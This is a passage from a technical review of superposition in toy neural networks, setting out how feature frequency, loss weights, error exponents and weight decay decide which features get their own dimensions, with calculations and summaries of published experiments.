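If all the features become rarer, the range in which they share dimensions widens. At a frequency of 1%, the sixth feature gets some capacity once V exceeds 0.018, but it gets a full dimension only from 2.46. The upper boundary never exceeds (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here, because the other five features still have two dimensions to share. If the network had only one dimension, giving it to the sixth feature would leave the others with nothing, and the boundary would be (k − 1)/2, or 89.5 at a frequency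 of 1%. How much a feature needs to matter to get its own dimension therefore depends heavily on how much capacity that leaves for the others.

In the quadratic model, the importance V is a coefficient in the target, not a loss weight on a separate output. The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to V squared, so dropping a feature with V = 1.82 causes 3.3 times as much loss as dropping one of the others. All interference also ends up in the same output, whereas in the autoencoder a loss weight multiplies the interference on one feature's output. For both reasons, 1.82 shouldn't be read as the loss weight at which a feature in an autoencoder gets its own dimension.

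### Unequal frequencies

Because all features have the same distribution, the solution doesn't cover a rare feature competing with a common one. The loss can be extended to that case, though. The following is an original calculation for two features in one dimension, with frequencies p₁ and p₂ and strengths uniform between −1 and 1 when active. The strengths no longer grow as a feature becomes rarer. Feature 2 gets the dimension to itself if

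v₂/v₁ ≥ (9/5 − p₁) / (2p₂)

Suppose one feature occurs 50% of the time and another 1%. To get the dimension to itself, the rare feature needs a coefficient 65 times that of the common one, while the common feature needs a coefficient only 1.8 times that of the rare one. If the coefficients are equal, the two features share the dimension, and the rare one has a capacity of about 0.31.

In the ReLU autoencoder, the corresponding ratios of loss weights were 199 and 3. The two sets of numbers measure different things, but in both models the threshold for a rare feature is roughly proportional to one over its frequency. The disadvantage of rare features is therefore not specific to the ReLU.

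### Comparison with trained networks

All these results describe networks with the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. To check them in practice, Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons over a range of sparsities and importances. Capacity followed the calculated pattern: it jumped from zero to a full dimension when features were common and rose gradually when they were rare. The pattern had the same general shape when they replaced the squares in both the target and the network with a ReLU or a GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. They compared whole diagrams and did not measure how far individual networks fell short of the optimum.

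Scherlis and colleagues also trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on six features, and the match was less close. The capacity of the feature whose importance varied stayed near 1/2 over a large part of the diagram instead of rising steadily. They attribute this to features being stored in opposite pairs. In the autoencoder with three dimensions, the feature still shared a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This didn't happen in the quadratic model or in the autoencoder with five dimensions.

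The arrangement of opposite pairs suggests why. Six features fit into three dimensions as three pairs, and a pair causes errors only when both its members are active. If one feature gets its own dimension, the other five have to share a plane, which can hold at most four nonzero vectors without a positive overlap between any two. Either the network drops a feature or errors occur even when a single feature is active. For rare features, this raises the loss far more than occasional errors within a pair, so the important feature needs a very large loss weight to get its own dimension. With five dimensions, the other five features have four dimensions left and need only one pair.

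### Groups of features

The two models also differ in their geometry. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a layer uses its whole capacity only if its nonzero vectors fall into mutually orthogonal groups. Within each group, the vectors must be balanced over all the directions of the subspace they span (a tight frame). The capacities in a group add up to the dimension of its subspace, and each is proportional to the vector's squared length. Two opposite vectors of equal length form a group of two in one dimension, a regular pentagon is a group of five in two dimensions, and a feature with a dedicated dimension is a group of one.

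In the quadratic model, all features that share dimensions belong to one large group. If one of them becomes more important, it can take a little capacity from each of the others. Its vector grows longer and more nearly orthogonal to the rest, and it splits off from the group when its capacity reaches 1. In the ReLU autoencoder, the groups are often small. The capacities of two features in an opposite pair must add up to 1, so one can gain capacity only if the other loses it, unless the groups themselves change. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that small groups benefit the autoencoder because the vector lengths in each group can be set separately. Small groups are also easier to interpret, since the axes can be chosen so that each mixes only a few features.

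*Spectral Superposition* reports that the ReLU autoencoder used nearly all its capacity across 3,200 training runs. The networks had 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. All features in a network had the same loss weight and sparsity. At high sparsity, a few vectors spread over more than one group. The result supports the assumption that networks use all their capacity, but it doesn't show that they divide it optimally, because a network can use all of it and still give a dimension to the wrong feature.

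*Spectral Superposition* starts from the condition that capacity is fully used and derives the same kind of groups. It relates each feature's capacity to its squared length through an eigenvalue of WWᵀ, which is shared by all features in the same group. This gives the capacities if the lengths are known, but it doesn't predict which features will get long vectors. An appendix includes plots for networks whose features differ in sparsity, but no formula linking a feature's frequency to its length. In the paper's analysis of training, balanced groups of equally sparse features are stable once they have formed, but the analysis doesn't establish that training reaches the best division from a random start.

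### How much sharing a readout can tolerate

Two arrangements can divide capacity the same way but produce different errors. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and caution that this one describes the geometry but doesn't bound the loss on a task. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout directly, using features that are either 0 or 1 and, again, the output ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The readout succeeds if the outputs are positive for exactly the active features.

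Suppose the network has to succeed for every combination of up to s active features. The bias on output i must then be low enough to keep the output at zero when s other features push it up, but high enough to keep it positive when feature i is active and s − 1 others push it down. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that suitable biases exist if and only if, for every feature i, the sum of its s largest positive overlaps and the magnitudes of its s − 1 most negative overlaps is less than ‖Wᵢ‖².

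Six features in three dimensions can each have a capacity of 1/2 if they are arranged as three opposite pairs, or as six unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps all have a size of 0.45. By this criterion, both arrangements guarantee success only for s = 1. But with opposite pairs, two active features cause a failure only if they belong to the same pair, which is true of 3 of the 15 possible combinations.

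Wider layers can handle many more active features at once. For balanced vectors with small overlaps, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout succeeds with high probability on random inputs if the expected number of active features is well below m/log n. Guaranteeing success for every combination of active features requires a much lower limit, which grows only as the square root of m if all overlaps have the same size and there are many more features than dimensions. These results apply to networks that have to recover every feature, and they don't account for loss weights or differences in feature frequency. They limit how many features can be active at once, but they don't determine which features a network should drop when it can't keep them all.

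## Toy networks trained with different loss weights and frequencies

The calculations so far give the arrangement with the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. To see which arrangement training does reach, a researcher can choose every loss weight and frequency for a toy network, train it, and read from W what happened to each feature. If two sets of networks differ only in the frequency of one feature, and their arrangements differ consistently, the frequency caused the difference. Researchers can't run such a controlled test on a language model because they can't set the frequencies of its features one at a time.

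### Loss weights in a falling series

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. Feature i had a loss weight of 0.7ⁱ, so the most important feature counted almost 900 times as much as the least important one. All features in a network had the same frequency, which ranged from 100% to 0.1% across networks. The researchers measured the length of each feature's vector and how strongly the other vectors projected onto its direction. The squared projections add up to 0 if the feature has the direction to itself, and to 1 or more if the other features together can activate that direction as strongly as the feature itself.

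When features were always active, the ReLU network behaved like a linear one. The five features with the largest loss weights got a dimension each, and the biases set the other 15 outputs to their average values. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own. At the highest sparsities, every feature shared dimensions with others. The networks then also used positive overlaps between features, along with negative biases that removed small amounts of interference. Networks with 80 features, 20 dimensions and loss weights of 0.9ⁱ showed much the same pattern.

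The two-feature calculation can explain why the most important features are the last to share a dimension. The following extension is original and assumes unit vectors, opposite pairs and no biases. A pair adds loss in proportion to the sum of its two loss weights, so the best partner for a new feature is the least important feature that still has its own dimension. The sixth feature therefore joins the fifth, the seventh joins the fourth, and so on until the tenth joins the first. Each pair forms once the frequency p is low enough that 2/p − 1 exceeds the ratio of the pair's larger loss weight to its smaller one. That ratio is 1.4 for the first pair and 25 for the last, so the pairs form at frequencies of about 82%, 51%, 29%, 15% and 8%. A feature with a larger loss weight therefore keeps its own dimension down to a lower frequency.

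### Phase diagrams for one extra feature

When 20 features change at once, it is hard to tell which change caused which. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with two features and one dimension. They kept the first feature's loss weight at 1, varied the second, "extra" feature's weight from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both features from 100% to 1%. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

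The resulting diagram had three regions. In one the network left out the extra feature, in another the two features shared the dimension, and in the third the dimension represented only the extra feature. These regions resembled the ones the researchers calculated from the exact losses of the three arrangements. At each boundary in the calculated diagram, the losses of two arrangements cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change in the loose sense of a sudden change, whereas in physics the term usually refers to a system of infinite size.

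By the 2/p − 1 rule, a feature with a frequency of 18% needs a loss weight 10 times that of its competitor to get the dimension alone. Rarer features would need a higher weight than any in the diagram. The two features always had the same frequency, so the experiment didn't test a rare feature against a common one.

A second diagram, for three features in two dimensions, adds the option of giving the extra feature its own dimension while the other two share one. The network can still drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, or pair the extra feature with one of the others. (For the calculated diagram, the researchers left out the arrangement in which all three share the plane.) In an original calculation with unit vectors and no biases, suppose the extra feature has a loss weight of V and the others have 1. Pairing the extra feature with one of the others gives a loss of p²(1 + V)/6,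 while pairing the other two gives p²/3, which is lower whenever V is greater than 1. At a frequency of 1%, the extra feature would need a loss weight of 199 to get the only dimension in a two-feature network. With three features and two dimensions, it only needs to be more important than the others, because they can share a dimension without either being dropped.

The threshold is much higher if the extra feature is rarer than the other two. Pairing the common features then causes errors more often than pairing the rare one with either of them. If the common features have frequency p and the rare one has frequency q, the rare feature gets its own dimension only if

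V ≥ 2p/q − 1

For frequencies of 50% and 1%, the required ratio of weights is 99. Inverse-frequency weights give a ratio of p/q, or 50, about half of what is needed. This calculation again assumes unit vectors and no biases, and Elhage and colleagues didn't test it in their networks.

### Changing the frequency of one feature

Elhage and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency by training networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions in which all features had the same loss weight and frequency. As the features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range of frequencies. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for the square antiprism, a shape with eight corners.

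The researchers then varied the frequency of one feature in a two-dimensional network where five features, with loss weights of 1 and frequencies of 5%, form a regular pentagon. When that feature became more frequent, the other four vectors moved away from it. When it became less frequent, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, at a frequency of roughly 2%, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite vectors for the other four features and no vector for the rare one.

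The loss weights never changed, so the feature's frequency alone made the network drop it. The switch came early because dropping the rare feature left the other four in two opposite pairs. Unlike a pentagon, this arrangement has no positive overlaps, so the readout of those four features improved.

Training did not reliably find the better arrangement. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts the weights, had trouble moving from one arrangement to another. They trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. A single run near the switching point could end in either arrangement, so how the network represents a feature there depends partly on the random starting weights. This problem was much worse with two hidden dimensions than with three.

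### Unequal frequencies combined with unequal loss weights

Most of these experiments kept either the loss weights or the frequencies equal. *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) varied both. It is a forum post about a first project in the field, but few others have tried the combination. Jain trained networks with five features and two dimensions in four scenarios, each with eight random starts, and then networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

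For the larger networks, Jain reports the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The square of this norm is roughly the number of features the network represents. The table gives the squared norms, which were calculated for this report from Jain's values.

| Scenario | Five features in two dimensions | Features represented out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | (not one of the four scenarios) | about 57 |
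| Important features are the most frequent | Most important features get dedicated dimensions | about 25 |
| Important features are the rarest | All represented features share | about 44 |
| Random frequencies | Some dedicated, some shared | about 33 |
| Equal loss weights, unequal frequencies | Most frequent features dropped, nearly all others share | about 41 |

In Jain's second scenario, the rarest features had the largest loss weights, as they would under inverse-frequency weighting. None of them got a dedicated dimension. This agrees with the calculated thresholds, which rise steeply as a feature becomes rarer.

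No network with unequal frequencies represented all five features, and Jain concludes that unequal frequencies probably always reduce the number of represented features. The comparison isn't controlled enough to support this. The post doesn't give the frequencies, and the scenarios may differ in how many features are active on average, which by itself changes how many are represented. The figure for equal frequencies also comes from one selected network, while each of the other figures is the highest from several runs.

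Networks with equal loss weights dropped the most frequent features. Jain had expected the opposite and had no explanation. One commenter suggested that frequent features take up too much room, and another that the biases account for features that are almost always active. The variance formula supports both suggestions. A feature that is active in every input, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, has a variance of 1/12, the same as a feature active in one third of inputs. A constant guess works equally well for both, but representing the first in a shared dimension disturbs the other readouts on every input. Jain objected that the networks didn't behave this way when loss weights varied. But in the scenario where the frequent features were also the most important, their larger loss weights meant that dropping them added more to the loss. If this explanation is right, the result applies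 to features that are active in a large share of inputs. Among features that are all rare, both the variance and the loss from dropping a feature rise with frequency.

### Loss weights that depend on context

A feature may matter in some inputs and not in others. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, another forum post, gives the example of a language model that reads comedies and tragedies. A feature that detects repetition might help only with the comedies, and one that detects exclamation marks only with the tragedies, even if both features are equally common in the two genres. The author expected such features to share dimensions readily, since they never matter at the same time.

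The test used 20 independent features and 10 dimensions. For each example, the program picked comedy or tragedy at random and set the loss weights to zero for the half of the features that didn't matter in that context. The networks represented about 16 to 18 features, as did networks with fixed loss weights. Features that mattered in the same context overlapped as often as features that mattered in different contexts. When the program set the feature values to zero instead of the loss weights, the network represented all 20 features, and features from the same context never overlapped.

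With only three random starts per condition and a comparison by eye, the experiment would be weak evidence alone. But the result follows from the loss. The network's output depends only on the input x, and the context c is independent of x, so

E[Iᵢ(c)(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²] = E[Iᵢ(c)] · E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²]

Only each feature's average loss weight matters, as a commenter on the post also pointed out. Two features that matter at different times still interfere when both are active, and the interference adds to the loss whenever either feature matters.

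The identity no longer holds if the input reveals the context. The author shows that one can then describe the same task with features such as "repetition in a comedy" and "exclamation mark in a tragedy". These are never active together, so they can share a dimension without loss. In the experiment, networks that received these combined features reached a lower loss. The post suggests that a deeper network might learn to form them on its own, but doesn't test this.

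### Ten thousand features

In small networks, a few regular shapes dominate the results. Guo and colleagues trained the same ReLU network at a much larger scale, mostly with 10,000 features, and varied the width of the hidden layer. All loss weights were equal, and the strengths of active features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. In the main example, an average of 50 features were active at once, so each was active 0.5% of the time.

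In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of length around 1 and the other with vectors of almost no length. Nothing in the data or the loss distinguished the features, so the random course of training must have decided which ones the network dropped. As the layer became wider, more features got vectors, and at widths of 350 and above, all 10,000 had vectors of nearly the same length.

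Guo and colleagues call the two states partial and full representation, and they call the width at which full representation begins the critical width. Every feature has a vector only in full representation, but superposition occurs in both states because the number of represented features always exceeded the number of dimensions. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and the loss falls slowly as the layer gets wider. Above the critical width, the loss comes from interference and roughly halves when the width doubles.

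Random starts mattered much less here than in the pentagon experiment. When the researchers repeated several settings with ten different starts, neither the loss nor the fraction of represented features varied visibly, so they ran most other settings only once. Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 made no difference.

### The partial random projection approximation

Calculating every overlap among 10,000 vectors is impractical, so Guo and colleagues use a five-step approximation that replaces the individual overlaps with their typical size.

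1. Suppose that r of the n features have vectors, all of the same length and with the same bias, and that the other n − r have none.
2. The loss from each dropped feature is its variance, which is nearly proportional to its frequency if the feature is rare.
3. The interference on a represented feature is a sum of many small contributions from the active features. Treat this sum as random noise with a normal distribution. Its variance is the number of active represented features, times the average squared strength, times the average squared overlap. For the overlap, use the smallest value that r vectors in m dimensions can have, (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). If r is much larger than m this is about 1/m, the same as for random directions, which gives the approximation its name.
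4. Find the vector length and bias that minimize the loss under this noise. A negative bias removes most of the noise from inactive features, and longer vectors make up for what the bias takes away from active ones.
5. Add the losses of both groups and choose the r that makes the total smallest. If the best r is n, the network represents every feature.

The critical width follows from how the two losses grow. Let E be the average number of active features and p = E/n their frequency. Dropping a feature adds about 4p/3 to the loss, however many others have vectors. Representing a feature adds about (2/3)p²(r/m) log(1/p), where log is the natural logarithm. This amount grows with r, because each new vector adds noise to all the other readouts. The total loss from interference therefore grows as r², and the best number of represented features is m/(p log(1/p)). It reaches n at a width of

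m* ≈ E log(n/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the simple formula gives 265, while the trained networks reached full representation at about 350. The formula gives the right order of magnitude but isn't exact. It holds only in the limit of very large networks with very sparse features. The full approximation, solved numerically, came closer to the trained networks.

The critical width depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and much less on the total number of features. According to the formula, increasing the total tenfold from 10,000, with the same number active, would raise the critical width from 265 to 380. Increasing the number of active features tenfold, with the total still at 10,000, would raise it to about 1,500. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, uses the same expression for the number of random measurements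 needed.

The approximation slightly overestimates the loss in wide layers. Guo and colleagues traced this to the normal distribution in step 3. In their trained networks, the average squared overlap was as small as possible, as assumed, but large positive interference was rarer than in a normal distribution with the same variance. More of the interference was negative, which lowered the loss because the ReLU removes negative interference, as in an opposite pair.

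### Rare features get vectors last

Guo and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal while keeping the loss weights equal. They ranked the features from most to least frequent and made the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−ε). They kept the average number of active features fixed, so only the spread of the frequencies changed. At ε = 0.2, with an average of 10 active features out of 10,000, the most frequent feature is about six times as frequent as the rarest.

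In narrow layers, the networks mostly represented the frequent features and dropped the rare ones. As the width increased, they represented rarer features too. Representing every feature took a wider layer than with equal frequencies, and the required width grew as the frequencies became more unequal. Because the number of active features stayed the same, this is better evidence than Jain's that unequal frequencies leave more features out. The total loss still fell, because the networks gave more space to the most frequent features.

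To measure that space, the researchers used the leverage score. Scale all nonzero vectors to length 1, call them ŵᵢ, and collect them in a matrix W̃. The score is

hᵢ = ŵᵢᵀ(W̃W̃ᵀ)⁻¹ŵᵢ

Like capacity, the score hᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means that the feature's vector is orthogonal to all the others. The scores add up to exactly m if the vectors span the whole layer. In a regular pentagon each score is 2/5, the same as the capacity. In general the score is at least as large as the capacity. The score is useful in large networks because the squared cosines between a feature's vector and all the others add up to about 1/hᵢ − 1. This relation closely matched the trained networks. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 represented features, the average score is 0.1, and the squared cosines for a feature with that score add up to about 9.

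More frequent features had higher scores and therefore less interference. They also had less negative biases and shorter vectors. A feature with little interference needs less of a negative bias to filter that interference out, so it also needs less extra length to compensate for the bias. Among represented features, a longer vector doesn't mean that a feature has more of the layer to itself. These networks had no weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also affects vector length.

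Guo and colleagues predicted the direction of all three effects by calculating how the best arrangement shifts when frequencies differ very slightly. The predicted effects were too large, as expected, because the frequencies in the experiments differed by much more than the calculation is meant for. The division into represented and dropped features was clear only up to an exponent of about 1. At an exponent of 2, vector lengths declined gradually from the most frequent feature to the rarest, with no gap between two groups.

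The experiments didn't vary loss weights, but the same approximation gives a rough estimate of their effect, which is original to this report. Dropping a feature adds loss in proportion to its loss weight times its frequency, p. Representing it adds noise to the other readouts in proportion to p alone, and the error on its own output is proportional to its loss weight times p log(1/p). All three terms contain p as a factor, so frequency affects the comparison only through the logarithm. If one feature were a hundred times rarer than the other 10,000 in the main example, it would need a loss weight only about 1.3 times theirs to get a vector at a width of 350. At 265, the critical width according to the simple formula, it would need about 8 times their weight. Both figures are far below the hundredfold difference in frequency, but these weights would only get the feature a vector, not a dedicated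 dimension. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimate uses the simplified formulas.

### When features occur together

Assuming that features are independent makes these experiments easy to interpret, but real data violate that assumption most clearly. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were always active together, whether the pairs merged depended on how often they were active. With three pairs in two dimensions, all six features had their own vectors below a frequency of about 5%. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged into a single direction, and between 25% and 50% all three did. A feature that always appears with another can therefore lose its separate direction when it is frequent but keep it when it is rarer. In a larger network, with two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were close to orthogonal and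 overlapped only with those of the other set.

Guo and colleagues varied a weaker form of dependence, in which some inputs have many active features and others have few. The critical width rose as the number of active features varied more between inputs.

With real word statistics, a word's frequency also affects whether its overlaps with other words are useful. Prieto and colleagues tested whether each word's overlaps in an autoencoder with 800 hidden dimensions helped to reconstruct it or were errors that the ReLU had to remove. The overlaps were mostly helpful for the 522 most frequent words but not for the other 4,073. Groups of related words also separated at different layer widths. In one layer, the names of the months were already orthogonal to one another while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Toy experiments with independent features may therefore overstate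 how much a frequent feature gains from having a dimension to itself.

The networks also differ from language models in architecture and loss. They compress their input through one linear layer, and their loss measures the squared error on each feature separately. A language model has many layers, and its loss measures only how well it predicts the next piece of text. That loss has no separate term for each feature, so a feature's effective loss weight depends on how much it contributes to the predictions. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their networks to real ones, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for other architectures and losses.

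## Toy networks trained with a different error exponent or weight penalty

Changing the error exponent or penalizing the network's weights can change how features are arranged, even if every frequency and loss weight stays the same. The toy networks so far minimized the square of each error. A higher exponent makes large errors count for more relative to small ones. A weight penalty favors short vectors, or vectors of some chosen length, regardless of the data.

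### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, varied the exponent in a network that has more functions to compute than neurons. The input has 100 features. Each is active 2% of the time, with a strength between −1 and 1, so two are active on average. The network has to output the ReLU of every feature. It has 50 ReLU neurons and no biases:

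y = W_out ReLU(W_in x)

Each neuron applies a ReLU to its own weighted sum, so the result depends on which neurons a feature uses as well as on the angles between vectors. The choice of neurons doesn't matter in the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, because its hidden layer has no activation function. One neuron can compute one of the functions exactly, but with half as many neurons as functions, the network has to ignore some functions or compute several with the same neurons.

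The network computed half the functions almost perfectly and ignored the rest under squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well under fourth-power error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the squared error for each feature on inputs where its strength was positive, then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of these 100 errors divided by their mean. It is 0 if all the errors are equal, and 1 if half of them are zero and the other half are equal. The coefficient was 0.999 under squared error. It was between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and different random starts changed it by at most 0.003. Sharing therefore occurred at every tested exponent above 2, not just at 4.

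This measure leaves out the false outputs a feature produces when it is inactive, but the fourth-power loss includes them. Under this loss, a network that computes half the functions exactly and ignores the others is about 28 times worse than the trained one, or about 26 times worse if it gives the best constant output for the ignored functions. In a variant with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the coefficient of variation was again low, at 0.06, but the researchers checked only the spread of errors there, not how the network worked.

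### The codes that the network learned

The weights from features to neurons were either small and negative, around −0.02, or large and positive, around 0.34. The neurons with a large weight from a given feature form that feature's codeword. Each codeword contained 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. Given these counts, two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs share one neuron or none.

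To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers placed the activations produced by one feature on the codeword neurons of another feature whose codeword had the same length. In every case, the second feature had the largest output. The output weights were close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard matrix for undoing a linear map as well as possible.

A simplified version of the network replaced the learned weights with three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. With the learned codewords, its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords designed by hand did as well (1.12 times) if every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords and the codewords overlapped little. Without the step that reduced overlaps, the loss was 1.7 to 1.9 times as large. The particular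 set of codewords therefore matters little, as long as no two features share many neurons.

No feature in this network has its own neuron. If all 100 features are represented about equally, none can have its own dimension either, because the layer has only 50 dimensions.

### A false start with squared error

Braun and co-workers introduced the task in 2025. Their network, trained with ordinary squared error, seemed to share neurons, and its loss was lower than a network could reach if it computed only 50 of the functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a flaw in the set-up.

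The network of Braun and co-workers had a residual connection, which carries the input around the neurons and adds it to their output. It also represented the features as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlapped slightly, so the residual connection added a little of each feature to the outputs for the others. Correcting for this is equivalent to changing the neurons' target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features. Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared without it. The neurons had reduced the loss by fitting part of the mixing, not by computing more of the intended functions.

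Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore removed the residual connection, which ruled out the mixing as an explanation for the result under higher exponents. The result under squared error shows that removing the connection didn't produce sharing by itself.

### Why the exponent makes a difference

A fourth-power error is a squared error multiplied by a weight that is itself the squared error:

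(y − y′)⁴ = (y − y′)² · (y − y′)²

Raising an error to the power q is the same as weighting the squared error by the size of the error to the power q − 2. With the fourth power, an error of 1 gets a weight of 1, while an error of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.01. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth power because this weighting should favor approximating all features over computing some perfectly and others not at all.

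The weight from a higher exponent depends on the size of the error, so it is large for a feature that the network ignores and shrinks as the network learns that feature. The loss weight Iᵢ, by contrast, is fixed for each feature throughout training.

This intuition doesn't explain why the change comes right above an exponent of 2, or why squared error leads to sharing in the compression network but not here. The position of the ReLU explains the difference between the networks. In the compression network, the ReLU comes after the readout, so storing a feature of frequency p as the opposite of another adds an error proportional only to p², while dropping it adds one proportional to p. Guo and colleagues use this to show that dropping all but m rare features is never optimal in that network. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the ReLU comes before the readout, so nothing filters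 the outputs, and a shared neuron can cause false outputs even when only one feature is active. The benefit of sharing and the interference are therefore both proportional to p, so making features rarer doesn't favor sharing as it does in the compression network.

The following calculation, which is original, shows how close the two options are. Suppose a single feature is active at strength 1. The correct output is 1 for that feature and 0 for the other 99. Listing the outputs for each of the 100 features in turn gives a 100-by-100 table, whose rank is at most 50 because all outputs pass through 50 neurons. If every feature's own output is d, this limit on the rank means that the squares of its 99 false outputs add up to at least d² on average. The squared error per feature is then at least

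(1 − d)² + d²

which is smallest at d = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Ignoring half the features gives an error of 0 for 50 features and 1 for the other 50, so the average is also 1/2. Sharing can at best tie.

Inputs with several active features probably break the tie. If two features with strengths of 0.5 and −0.5 share a neuron with equal weights, their contributions cancel and the neuron outputs 0, although the correct output for the first feature is 0.5. This can't happen when a neuron represents only one feature. About 60% of inputs have two or more active features, so these errors are frequent enough to matter.

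For a higher exponent q, suppose the false outputs all have the same size, which is the best case for sharing. The error per feature becomes

(1 − d)^q + 99(d/√99)^q

while the error from ignoring half the features stays at 1/2. At an exponent of 2.5 the smallest possible value is about 0.18. At an exponent of 4 it is about 0.006, with d = 0.82. Sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones, each about 0.08 in this example, and any exponent above 2 makes the small ones count for less than their squares. The trained network did not reach this ideal, since it was about 28 times better than ignoring half the features rather than 90 times. But its own outputs were too low by about the amount the calculation predicts, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the reduced slope in the same way, as a means of reducing the false outputs of inactive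 features.

All 100 features had the same frequency, so the experiment doesn't test whether a higher exponent helps rare ones. The calculation for two features in one dimension gives some indication. With unit vectors, no biases and strengths uniform between 0 and 1, replacing the square with the power q raises the loss weight ratio at which feature 2 gets the dimension alone from 2/p₂ − 1 to

I₂/I₁ ≥ (q + 2)/(2p₂) − 1

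For features with frequencies of 50% and 1%, changing from squared to fourth-power error raises the rare feature's threshold from 199 to 299 and the common feature's from 3 to 5. With equal loss weights, dropping the rare feature adds twice as much loss as sharing under squared error and three times as much under fourth-power error. A higher exponent therefore favors sharing a dimension, both over dropping a rare feature and over giving a feature its own dimension.

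### Weight decay and the number of represented features

Many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that it can determine how many features a network represents even when the data stay the same. They used the ReLU compression network with squared error and equal loss weights. After each ordinary training step, they also changed the length of every representation vector:

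- if γ ≥ 0, Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ
- if γ < 0, Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)Wᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and γ is the strength of the weight decay. A positive γ gives ordinary weight decay, while a negative γ pulls every vector toward length 1.

The two rules differ most for very short vectors. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a γ of 1, weight decay shortens a vector of length 0.5 by 0.005 and one of length 0.01 by only 0.0001. With a γ of −1, the pull lengthens the first vector by 0.005 and the second by 0.0099, which nearly doubles it. Under this rule, a feature's vector can stay close to zero only if the loss shortens it just as strongly.

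Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. On average, one feature was active, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2, a cutoff that worked well because most lengths were close to 0 or 1. With negative weight decay γ, nearly every feature was represented. With a sufficiently large positive γ, the represented fraction fell to roughly m/n, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. At 100 dimensions, that is a tenth of the features, and they were mainly the most frequent ones. The networks came closest to the ideal case, in which exactly the m most frequent features are represented, at a γ of around 0.5. Stronger decay sometimes removed features that the network still had room for.

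The result held in larger networks with 10,240 features, whether feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power of rank, or linearly. In all three cases, a γ of −1 gave every feature a vector, while a γ of 0.1 left the represented fraction close to m/n.

An original calculation for a single feature shows why weight decay removes rare features first. Suppose the feature has frequency p, loss weight I and a vector of squared length s, and that no other feature interferes with it. Strengths are uniform between 0 and 2, as in these experiments, so their average square is 4/3. Adding a penalty of λs to the loss gives

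(4/3)Ip(1 − s)² + λs

which is smallest at s = 1 − 3λ/(8Ip), or at s = 0 if Ip is below 3λ/8. The penalty on a unit vector is the same for every feature, but the benefit of representing the feature is proportional to Ip. Rare features therefore fall below the cutoff first. Inverse-frequency loss weights would make Ip equal for all features and remove this disadvantage, though Liu and colleagues didn't vary loss weights. They also used an optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss and rescales that gradient, so the exact cutoff doesn't apply to their networks.

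Among networks of the same width, those that represented more features had a lower squared error, so weight decay had kept the others from a better solution. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that, above a critical width, a network with equally frequent features does best by representing all of them. With one active feature on average, their simple formula gives a critical width of only about 7 dimensions for 1,000 features and 9 for 10,240. The comparison is rough, because the formula assumes many active features and because unequal frequencies raise the critical width. But most of the networks were much wider than this, so a shortage of dimensions probably doesn't explain why those with positive weight decay left out so many features.

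### How the loss falls as the layer gets wider

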